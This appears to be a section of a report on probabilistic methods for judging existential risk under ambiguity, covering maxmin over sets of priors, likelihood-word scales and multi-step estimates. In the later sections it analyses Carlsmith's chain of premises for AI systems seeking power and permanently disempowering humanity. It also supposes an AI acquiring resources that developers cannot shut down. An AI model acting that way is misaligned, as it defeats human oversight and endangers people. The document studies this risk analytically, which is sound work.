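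|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Laboratory research, attacks and wars | 0.0055% to 0.027% | Decline | Decline |
| Medium | The same and the survey | 0.0055% to 2% | Act | Decline |
| High | A wider range set by judgment | 0% to 10% | Act | Act |

The order in which the analyst adds the models matters as much as the models themselves. If the analyst starts with the survey because it covered the right event, even the smallest set gives a risk of 2%, and with a threshold of 1%, maxmin favours acting at every level. Roussos and colleagues recommend that an analyst who cannot defend any starting point or statistical method use the whole range of the models and give it only low confidence. This fits biological risk better than the order in the table. The range from 0.0055% to 2% would then have low confidence, and a high-stakes decision would need a wider set than the models can support.

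Existential risk also makes the stakes difficult to measure. Hill (2013) defines them by the worst consequence an option could have. Human extinction is possible with or without most protective measures, so every decision about them would have the highest stakes and use the largest set of priors, leaving the smaller sets unused.

Another way to measure the stakes is by the largest loss a wrong choice could cause. The measure in Example 1 costs 1 and removes a tenth of a possible loss of 1,000, so wrongly rejecting it could mean a loss of up to about 100. A pilot scheme that costs 0.01 and removes a thousandth of the risk has the same action threshold of 1%, but wrongly rejecting it could mean a loss of only about 1. If the pilot requires low confidence and the full measure requires medium confidence, maxmin rejects the pilot and adopts the full measure. It would also reject a hundred such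 pilots considered one at a time, even if together they did exactly what the full measure does. To avoid this, the decision maker should assess the stakes of the whole programme before dividing it into separate decisions.

### Who chooses the level of confidence

An obvious objection is that this seems to replace an arbitrary set of priors with an arbitrary rule for selecting one, because the analyst is free to choose how confidence depends on stakes. The evidence doesn't determine whether a $250 billion programme calls for medium or high confidence, even though the decision to adopt it can depend on this choice.

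Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replies that experts supply the nested sets, while the policymaker decides how much confidence the stakes require, because that is a value judgment. He imagines Ann and Bob, who have the same beliefs about an urn and differ only in how willing they are to rely on uncertain ones. Both consider the same bet with $1 billion at stake. Ann uses every probability of drawing black from 0% to 100%, while Bob uses only 25% to 75%. Ann also holds the beliefs behind Bob's narrower range, but not with enough confidence to rely on them for so large a bet.

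This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since standard decision theory also leaves the utility function to the decision maker. It also clarifies who is responsible for what. A government that rejects a protective measure because the case for it rests on a low-confidence estimate has to defend that choice itself instead of attributing it to the scientists.

The reply is less convincing if the policymaker has already seen the intervals, because she can then choose whichever level supports the decision she wants. She should therefore fix the link in advance and apply it to other decisions of similar importance. Roussos and colleagues suggest that public and political debate could help settle the appropriate level.

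The division of labour is also less clear-cut than Hill suggests. Roussos and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence are partly conventional. In their example, the modellers doubted one model because it was built for another region, so the insurer moved a boundary to keep the price from depending on that model. For biological risk, experts would have to decide whether the survey deserves medium confidence and how far the widest set should extend. They should explain these choices before they know what level of confidence the policymaker will require, since an expert who wants the measure adopted could otherwise influence the decision by moving a boundary.

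## Converting likelihood words into probability intervals

Many official assessments describe a risk with a word such as "unlikely" instead of a number. Some of the bodies that write these assessments also publish a table giving a probability interval for each word, and an analyst could use that interval directly in her set of priors. In decisions like Example 1, maxmin then depends only on the upper end of the interval, which a committee chose for other purposes.

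### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC assesses climate research for governments. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven likelihood terms for its authors:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
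| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The intervals overlap, so an event with a probability of 0.5% counts as exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely. Under the guidance, the boundaries are "fuzzy", and a narrower range or a full distribution is preferable when authors have enough information to give one.

A separate scale, from very low to very high, expresses confidence in a finding. Authors choose the level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Confidence is not a probability, so someone with low confidence in the finding that AI will cause a catastrophe may still think a catastrophe quite probable.

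Under the guidance, authors should give the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only the levels of evidence and agreement. A panel on extinction from AI that followed this guidance strictly might write only "limited evidence, low agreement". An analyst with no other source would then have to allow every probability from 0 to 1.

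Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) still use the framework in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, and suggest basing confidence statements on systematic reviews.

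An IPCC term is also usually the agreed view of a team. If nine authors put a risk at 0.5% and a tenth puts it at 5%, they may settle on "exceptionally unlikely", which leaves the tenth author's estimate outside the interval. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own assessments before the discussion. Those assessments would be more useful for constructing a set of priors than the agreed term.

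### Three other official scales

British intelligence analysts also use seven terms, but with gaps between the intervals. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines a "remote chance" as a probability of up to about 5% and "highly unlikely" as about 10% to 20%, so no term covers a probability of 7%.

American intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Its lowest terms, "almost no chance" and "remote", mean 1% to 5%, so no term covers a probability below 1%. Dhami (2018) found that, in practice, intelligence analysts use a wide variety of expressions and may use some official terms differently from how their organisations prescribe.

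The UK's National Risk Register expresses likelihood in five numerical bands instead of words: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25% (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). These are probabilities over two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. The government puts a pandemic in the 5% to 25% band, but in its scenario up to half the population has symptoms, which need not be a global catastrophe. It treats AI as a chronic risk and assesses it by a separate method, so AI has no band.

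### The lowest band in Example 1

Suppose an expert believes that the catastrophe in Example 1 has a probability of 0.1%. The table shows what happens if the analyst replaces this number with the interval from each scale. A threshold of 3% corresponds to a measure that costs 3 instead of 1.

| Scale | Term or band for 0.1% | Interval | Highest cost worth paying | Maxmin, threshold 1% | Maxmin, threshold 3% |
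|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own number | None | 0.1% | 0.1 | Decline | Decline |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% | 1 | Tie | Decline |
| UK intelligence | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | 5 | Act | Act |
| US intelligence | Almost no chance (nearest term) | 1% to 5% | 5 | Act | Act |
| UK risk register | Lowest band | Below 0.2% | 0.2 | Decline | Decline |

The expert's belief is the same in every row, but the decision changes with the scale. An expert who assigned a probability of one in a million would get the same terms, and therefore the same decisions, as one who assigned 0.1%. The IPCC's lowest band is too coarse to capture the disagreements in the XPT, since about three quarters of the superforecasters gave extinction from AI a probability below 1%. The band's fuzzy boundary is a further problem here, because the decision maker would decline if the upper end were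 0.9% but act if it were 1.1%.

The risk register gives probabilities over short periods, which makes its scale appear the finest. A constant risk of 0.2% every five years amounts to 3.9% over a century, and 0.2% every two years amounts to 9.5%. If the measure protects for a century, a maxmin chooser who uses the register's lowest band will therefore act at both thresholds.

Some official methods exclude very small risks. Older guidance for the UK's national risk assessment appears to exclude scenarios with a chance below 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years (UK Government, 2024). The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 is one in a million, which would fall below that limit. However, the guidance is inconsistent, because it also gives the limit as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.

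A band is a rounded report of a belief, so its width does not measure the ambiguity in that belief. The expert in the table may have an exact credence of 0.1%, or a range from 0.05% to 0.2%. Either way, an interval from 0% to 5% contains many probabilities that she considers unreasonable. The analyst should ask her for her own numbers wherever possible. If only the word is available, as in an old report, the analyst can check whether the two ends of the band lead to the same decision. If they do not, the word does not provide enough information to settle the decision.

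### How readers interpret the words

A policymaker who reads "very unlikely" may not have the official interval in mind. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them altered to include negative terms. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was intended to convey.

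One group saw only the likelihood words. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time. A third saw the IPCC's interval beside each term in the sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower interval there. The table below combines the first two groups into one and the last two into another.

| Term | IPCC interval | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
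| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |

Without numbers in the text, the median participant gave "very unlikely" and "unlikely" the same probability. The separate table helped little, raising the share of participants whose whole range for "very unlikely" fitted the guidelines from 4.6% to 7.5%. Numbers in the sentence itself reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's intervals from 53% to 41%. Participants also gave narrower ranges when the stated interval was narrower. Their median range for "very unlikely" was 12 percentage points wide with the narrower interval and 20 with the wider one.

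In Example 1, a maxmin chooser who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33% would pay up to 33 for the measure. The limit would be only 10 using the IPCC's own upper end, and 17 using the median estimate of readers who had seen the numbers.

The result also holds outside Illinois. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words brought their estimates closer to the intended values. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that adding the numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme words.

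This problem especially affects risks of catastrophe because the IPCC's terms for low probabilities are all negatively worded. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the 2009 data and found that negative wording made readers' judgments worse. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that readers may also adjust a term to the severity of the event. The same word could therefore suggest different probabilities for a heat wave and for human extinction.

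One proposed remedy is to redefine the terms to fit ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new intervals from what American participants took the words to mean in daily life. Budescu reports that about 40% of British and Australian interpretations fitted the new intervals, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

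A scale that followed how people use these terms would be worse for existential risk. People use "very unlikely" for probabilities well above 10%, so the scale would have even less room to distinguish 1% from one in a million. Budescu's other suggestion, to print a numerical range with every term and let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, is more useful. A report could then read "exceptionally unlikely (0.01% to 0.1%)". Neither the 2009 experiment nor the multinational one included "exceptionally unlikely", so they do not show how readers would interpret such a phrase.

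### Joining a likelihood to a confidence level

Intelligence services also report confidence separately from likelihood. UK analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ICD 203 forbids American analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it.

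Reporting likelihood and confidence separately leaves the decision maker to work out how to combine them. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill do this with Hill's nested sets of probability assignments, in which a higher level of confidence corresponds to a larger set. "Very unlikely, with medium confidence" then means that every assignment in the medium-confidence set gives the event a probability of at most 10%.

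On this account, the same evidence can support several statements at once. A panel could report with low confidence that a catastrophe is exceptionally unlikely (at most 1%), with medium confidence that it is very unlikely (at most 10%), and with high confidence that it is unlikely (at most 33%). Suppose the measure is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. A maxmin chooser then declines it if she is willing to rely on low confidence, and adopts it if she requires medium or high confidence.

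The account also prevents a panel from calling an event likely with low confidence and unlikely with high confidence. The low-confidence set of priors lies inside the high-confidence set, so its members would have to give the event both a high and a low probability. A decision maker needs both terms, because the likelihood supplies the interval and the confidence level indicates how far to rely on it. Because the IPCC reserves likelihoods for high-confidence findings, it leaves out the narrower intervals that a decision maker might accept when less is at stake.

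### A logarithmic scale for rare catastrophes

For rare catastrophes, an analyst could use bands whose ends differ by a roughly constant factor. One version uses 3% to 10%, 1% to 3%, 0.3% to 1%, 0.1% to 0.3%, and so on down to one in a million, with each band including its lower end. The table applies these bands to the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100. The costs in the table are the most a maxmin chooser would pay for a measure that removes a tenth of the risk, as in Example 1.

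| Cause | Median | Cost, median itself | Cost, IPCC band | Logarithmic band | Cost, logarithmic band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 0.38 | 1 | 0.3% to 1% | 1 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01% to 0.03% | 0.03 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.0018 | 1 | 0.001% to 0.003% | 0.003 |

All three medians fall in the IPCC's lowest band, although the largest is about 200 times the smallest. The logarithmic scale's main advantage is that it limits rounding error. The upper end of a band is never more than about 3.3 times the expert's estimate, whereas the 1% at the top of the IPCC's lowest band is 10,000 times an estimate of one in a million. If the action threshold lies outside an expert's band, the band leads to the same decision as her exact number, so the analyst needs to ask her for a number only if the threshold lies within the band or at its edge.

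Anything below the lowest boundary will still share an upper probability of one in a million, so the analyst should set that boundary below the smallest action threshold the decision maker is likely to face. She should label the bands with numbers alone, because English is unlikely to have ten phrases for small probabilities that readers could rank correctly. In a 2009 study, participants who saw only the IPCC's words already made an average of 1.8 ordering errors each.

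Ten bands may suggest more precision than the experts have. An unsure expert can choose several neighbouring bands, and the analyst can enter the whole interval they cover. A harder problem is that the scale itself could influence the answers, as the "1 in X" format and its examples seem to have done in Karger's experiment. The analyst could test for this by asking a random half of the panel for plain percentages.

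Calibrating the scale means checking that events which experts place in a band happen about as often as the band implies. An analyst would need around 5,000 independent forecasts to tell a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%. She would expect 5 events at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. If she treated ten or more events as a sign of the higher rate, she would be wrong about 3% of the time when the true rate was 0.1% and 7% of the time when it was 0.3%. Telling one in a million from three in a million with the same error rates would take about 5 million forecasts.

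Only common hazards with good records, such as equipment failures or insured accidents, could provide so many cases. Experts could show that they use the lower bands sensibly for these hazards, but as with seed questions, this would not prove that they can do so for an event without precedent. The analyst would also need an experiment like Budescu's for the lowest bands, to find out whether policymakers treat "0.01% to 0.03%" differently from "0.3% to 1%".

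## Carrying intervals through a multi-step estimate

Some estimates of existential risk multiply the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen, as the laboratory estimate for biological risk did. A single step is often easier to judge than the whole chain, and critics can say which step they disagree with. But someone who is unsure about every step may get a very wide range for the total, and its width depends on how she assumes the steps are related.

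### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

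65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so an analyst cannot tell which steps he changed.

Twelve people published reviews with their own probabilities, and their totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine of them gave a number for every premise. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reports their medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

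| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, lowest | Nine reviewers, highest | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 25% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% | 80% | 58% |
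| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5% | 0.00000125% | 54% | 0.2% |
| Lowest, highest or median stated total | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

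The product of the lowest answers is one sixteenth of the lowest total any reviewer gave, and the product of the highest answers is also below the highest total. Daniel Kokotajlo put the total at 65%, although his six answers multiply to 44%. In Example 1, a maxmin chooser would pay up to 54 for the protective measure if she multiplied the highest answers, 44 if she multiplied each reviewer's answers separately, and 65 if she used the stated totals.

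Carlsmith thinks the disagreement about the sixth premise is largely a matter of philosophy or ethics. One reviewer who gave it 50%, for example, thought the AI systems' values might turn out better than humanity's. An analyst could therefore stop at the fifth premise and let the decision maker judge, when setting the loss, how bad disempowerment would be.

### How quickly the range widens

Suppose an expert gives a range from 40% to 80% for each of six steps, each time assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If her single best estimate is 60% at every step, her total is 0.6⁶ = 4.7%. The product of the lower ends is 0.4⁶ = 0.4%, and the product of the upper ends is 0.8⁶ = 26%. The upper end is twice the lower end at each step, so the upper total is 2⁶ = 64 times the lower total.

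Moderate uncertainty at each step is enough to produce such a range. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the total varied from about 1% to about 40%. Six steps would produce the same roughly 40-fold spread if the highest value at each step were 1.85 times the lowest.

The width of the final range also depends on the number of steps. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. With the same factor of 1.85 at each step, the highest total would be only about six times the lowest. An analyst who merges steps should therefore ask for a new range for each merged step, because merging does not remove the doubts about the original steps.

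A few answers can account for most of the width. David Thorstad's answers of 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth are far below everyone else's. Without him, the product of the lowest answers rises to 0.019%, which is still below 0.4%, the lowest total stated by the other eight reviewers. If a measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 0.1%, all eight would support it, but a unanimity rule applied to the multiplied range would reject it.

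### When any combination is reasonable

Multiplying the bounds is right if every admissible probability for one step can be combined with every admissible probability for the others. Economists call a set with this property rectangular. If a rectangular set contains two probability assignments, it also contains the assignment that takes the first step's probability from one and the next step's conditional probability from the other.

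This can be a fair description if separate panels judge separate steps. Machine learning researchers might judge whether safe systems are hard to build, while specialists in weapons and government judge whether unsafe ones could disempower humanity. If the second panel's answers do not depend on which researcher is right, the analyst has no reason to exclude any pairing of answers from the two panels.

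Multiplying the bounds for each step describes expert disagreement poorly if the same people judge every step and their answers offset one another. Suppose expert A gives 80% to the first of two steps and 20% to the second, and expert B gives 20% and 80%. Each puts the total at 16%, and so does every weighted average of their assignments. But multiplying the bounds gives a range from 4% to 64%. If a measure is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 20%, maxmin would then favour it even though both experts oppose it. The same can happen when an analyst combines intervals for two separate risks.

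The same problem can arise within one person's range. She may be unsure whether misaligned systems will act early, while they are still weak. If they do, a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely, but permanent disempowerment less likely, because people would have time to respond. The highest probabilities for the two steps then rest on different assumptions, and multiplying them overstates her upper probability. But if one consideration raises the probability of every step, the highest values can all hold at once, and she can multiply them.

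Another argument for rectangular sets does not depend on what the experts believe. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that a maxmin chooser's preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if her set is rectangular and she updates every prior in it by Bayes' rule. Dynamic consistency means, roughly, that she will still want to follow her plan after learning how the early steps turned out. Ceron and Vergopoulos, in *Objective rationality and recursive multiple priors*, describe a decision maker who achieves dynamic consistency by replacing the set given by her objective information with its "rectangular hull", which adds the missing combinations.

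For the nine reviewers, the rectangular hull gives a range of 0.00000125% to 54%. A government that will decide again as the steps unfold has a reason to use that range, even though no reviewer would accept either end. A government that will make only one decision, before any of the steps is settled, gains nothing from combining different reviewers' answers. It should multiply each reviewer's own answers first and form the set from the products.

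### Unknown dependence between steps

All of this assumes the experts gave conditional probabilities. An analyst who takes the probability of each step from a separate survey may have only unconditional ones, such as the probability that advanced AI arrives by 2070 and the probability that nobody has found a reliable way to control it by then. Multiplying these probabilities is correct if the steps are independent, which they may not be.

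The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the widest possible range. If the steps have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that they all happen is at least

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1))

and at most the smallest of p₁ to pₙ. The upper bound holds because a chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step. The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the steps' separate probabilities of failing. If the analyst has a range for each step, she uses the lower ends for the lower bound and the upper ends for the upper bound.

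| What is known about the six steps | Each is 60% | Each is 40% to 80% | Maxmin with the ranges, threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities are conditional, or the steps are independent | 4.7% | 0.4% to 26% | Decline |
| No step is less likely after the earlier ones have happened | 4.7% to 60% | 0.4% to 80% | Act |
| Nothing about their dependence | 0% to 60% | 0% to 80% | Act |

If nobody knows how the steps are connected, the range is so wide that it hardly helps, unless every step is nearly certain. Treating Carlsmith's six figures as unconditional would give a range from 0% to 40% instead of his 5%, while six steps of 95% each would give 70% to 95%.

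The second row of the table shows that even a rough answer can help. If the experts agree that the early steps would not make the later ones less likely, the lower end rises from 0% to 0.4%, or from 0% to 4.7% if each step has a probability of exactly 60%. The upper end does not change, so a maxmin chooser still needs the conditional probabilities.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) raises a similar issue about a "Swiss cheese" model of AI risk, in which a disaster must get through several layers of protection. He argues that the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more probable than a person with no reason to favour any outcome might first think. If each of four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6% if they are independent, but 50% if they always fail together.

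### Simulating the steps

A simulation usually gives a narrower range than multiplying the bounds. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (forum name Froolow) asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate a version of Carlsmith's steps. Their estimates assumed that artificial general intelligence will be invented and were not limited to a particular period. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

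Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which multiplied together one respondent's answer, chosen at random, for each step. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method to study why humans have found no alien civilisations. Just over half of Bates's simulations gave a risk below 3%, about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more, and the geometric mean was 1.6%.

The low results are common because even one very low answer is likely to make the total low, and high answers at other steps cannot make up for it. For example, four steps of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step of 100% does not change the total.

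The narrowing requires two assumptions beyond the intervals themselves. The simulation weights the values within each range, and it draws the steps independently, which makes it rare for all of them to be high or all of them to be low. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. An overall probability of 26% requires six high draws, which happens in about one of every 64 simulations. The middle 90% of the results run from 0.8% to 13%, so the upper end is 16 times the lower end instead of 64 times. A measure with a threshold of 20% passes the maxmin test with the full range, but fails if the decision maker uses only this middle part as her set.

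If the doubts are completely linked, so that either all six steps are 40% or all are 80%, half the simulations give 0.4% and half give 26%. The narrowing disappears, and the average total rises from 4.7% to 13%. Carlsmith also found that sampling from distributions narrowed his range, but noted that this method misses some correlations.

The reviewers' answers suggest that such correlations exist. Averaging the nine answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. The second figure is higher because people who gave high answers to one premise tended to give high answers to others. Drawing each step from a different person, as Bates did, removes this pattern and produces a combination of opinions that perhaps nobody holds.

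Bates's headline figure also depends on the choice of average. The expected loss in Example 1 is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, so a person who is unsure of that probability should use its arithmetic mean. Suppose she gives equal weight to a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 40%. The arithmetic mean is 20%, while the geometric mean (calculated from the odds) is 2.5%. If the measure costs 10, its threshold is 10%, so she would reject it if she used the geometric mean, even though it would reduce her expected loss by 20.

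A geometric mean is easier to defend as a way of pooling several people's forecasts. But Bates does not want readers to rely on any single average. He mainly recommends finding out whether the risk is low or high, because the average may describe neither case well. This advice is sensible and does not require the steps to be independent.

### Whether many steps make the total too low

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes and answers him. Yudkowsky mainly complains that people do not change their other beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. He suspects that Nate Silver made this mistake when he divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. For the later stages, Silver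 should have imagined what he would think after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can lower the overall probability by listing more steps. If no expert gives any step more than 90%, the upper probability cannot exceed about 53% with six steps, 35% with ten or 12% with twenty. Under maxmin, a measure with a threshold of 30% could therefore pass with ten steps and fail with twenty, even if nobody has learned anything new.

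Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and takes this as a reason to trust such estimates less, but he still thinks the method is useful. Businesses often estimate what share of potential customers will buy something by estimating the share that passes each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. He also recommends checking the answers against each other. Someone who gives 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China should give more than 50% to war with at least one of them, unless she thinks the two wars would always happen together.

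Carlsmith adds that a direct estimate has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. He tried to limit the effect of the format by restating his argument with fewer premises and in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and by keeping his answers consistent across versions. He doubts this helped much, since he was already used to the six premises.

The evidence for a bias is suggestive but weak. The superforecasters' median total was 1%, while their medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%. Bates's respondents gave an average total of 23.2% when asked directly, while their average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7%. But both products combine different people's answers, so each person's own answers may have been consistent. Among the nine reviewers, only Kokotajlo gave a total far from his own product, and the others may have calculated their totals from their steps.

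Nate Soares, another reviewer, objected that survival should be the outcome that requires many things to go right. If six steps have a probability of 60% each, the probability of catastrophe is 4.7% when catastrophe requires all six and 95.3% when survival does. A person who answers "about 60%" to any difficult question could therefore give either result, depending on which outcome the chain describes.

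An analyst can test for these effects by asking each expert for a direct estimate of the total before showing her the steps. If this differs from the total the steps produce, the expert should look for the cause, such as a step where she forgot to assume the earlier ones. If she cannot decide between the two totals, the analyst can use them as the ends of her range. In Kokotajlo's case, that range would be 44% to 65%.

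### Routes outside the chain

A chain also underestimates the total risk if catastrophe can happen without all of its steps. Carlsmith says his 5% is a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one that does not look attractive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause.

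Carlsmith replies that the six premises still represent his main uncertainties, and that he would be much less worried if one of them proved false. Kaufman similarly defends his own chain, which estimated the chance of reviving a frozen person. He saw only one realistic route and considered the alternatives too improbable to matter. This defence is less convincing for AI, where even Carlsmith can name several other routes.

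If *s* is the probability of catastrophe through the chain, and *o* is the probability of catastrophe by another route if the chain fails, the total is

p = s + (1 − s)o.

The reviewer Eli Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's chain and about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, so his *o* is between 7% and 14%.

Other routes can matter most at the lower end of the interval. Suppose *s* is between 0.4% and 26%, as in the simple example, and *o* is between 0.5% and 3%. The total runs from 0.9% to 28%, so the lower probability more than doubles while the upper one hardly changes. With a threshold of 0.5%, a unanimity rule would now favour the measure, whereas maxmin would favour it with or without the other routes.

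### Choosing steps that would change the estimate

A conditional tree avoids this omission because it includes the probability of catastrophe both if an event happens and if it does not. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses such trees to find the events that would be most informative about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters. Each participant estimated the risk, then named events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear criteria for the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or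 did not happen.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. Suppose she puts the risk at 2%. One question is about an event that has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 8%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 1.3% if the event does not happen, so her average change is 1.2 percentage points. Another question is about an event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Her average change is about 0.1 points, so this question is much less useful.

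The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, while the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.3%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms. The experts also valued questions about whether developers had made AI pursue the intended goals.

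These results come from very few people, and the experts were all highly concerned about AI while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. The process was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They calculated each person's score before averaging, because averaging the forecasts first can give quite a different result.

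An analyst who cannot build a full tree can start with the steps that people dispute most. Among Carlsmith's premises, these are the third, where the highest answer is 800 times the lowest, and the fifth, where it is 190 times the lowest. Bates also found that the step from damage to disempowerment was one of the two that best separated low-risk simulations from high-risk ones. Asking experts about early signs of that step, such as whether developers manage to shut down a system that has begun to acquire resources, would therefore be a better use of their time than asking another question about incentives.

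## Revising the set when new evidence arrives

Suppose an AI system begins to acquire resources, and its developers can't shut it down for several days. An analyst who built her set of priors before this early sign appeared now has to revise it. The standard rule is to update every prior in the set by Bayes' theorem and keep all the results. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives this rule from axioms about a person's preferences.

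### Updating every prior

Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it will not:

odds after the evidence = k × odds before,

where k = P(evidence | catastrophe)/P(evidence | no catastrophe). This likelihood ratio is 5 if the evidence is five times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not.

We treat the XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, as the estimates of two experts. The last column of the table gives the most that a maxmin chooser would pay for the measure in Example 1.

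| What the experts think of the evidence | Interval | Ratio of odds | Gap in percentage points | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.38% to 3% | 8.1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Both: k = 5 | 1.9% to 13.4% | 8.1 | 11.5 | 13.4 |
| Both: k = 1/5 | 0.08% to 0.61% | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Low expert: k = 1; high expert: k = 5 | 0.38% to 13.4% | 41 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Low expert: k = 5; high expert: k = 1 | 1.9% to 3% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3 |

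When the experts agree on how strong the evidence is, the ratio of their odds stays the same after they update. The gap between their probabilities, in percentage points, grows after bad news and shrinks after good news, so a government that measures disagreement by this gap could think an incident had divided the experts when they had all responded to it identically.

Experts can also disagree about what the evidence means. The low expert might see the failed shutdown as an ordinary software fault with no bearing on extinction, while the high expert sees it as a sign that developers are losing control. Blake and Yael, the opponents in the adversarial collaboration, disagreed in this way, since their forecasts imply likelihood ratios of about 1.1 and 1.5 for the same test result. The analyst should ask each expert in advance how probable the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming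 and if it were not.

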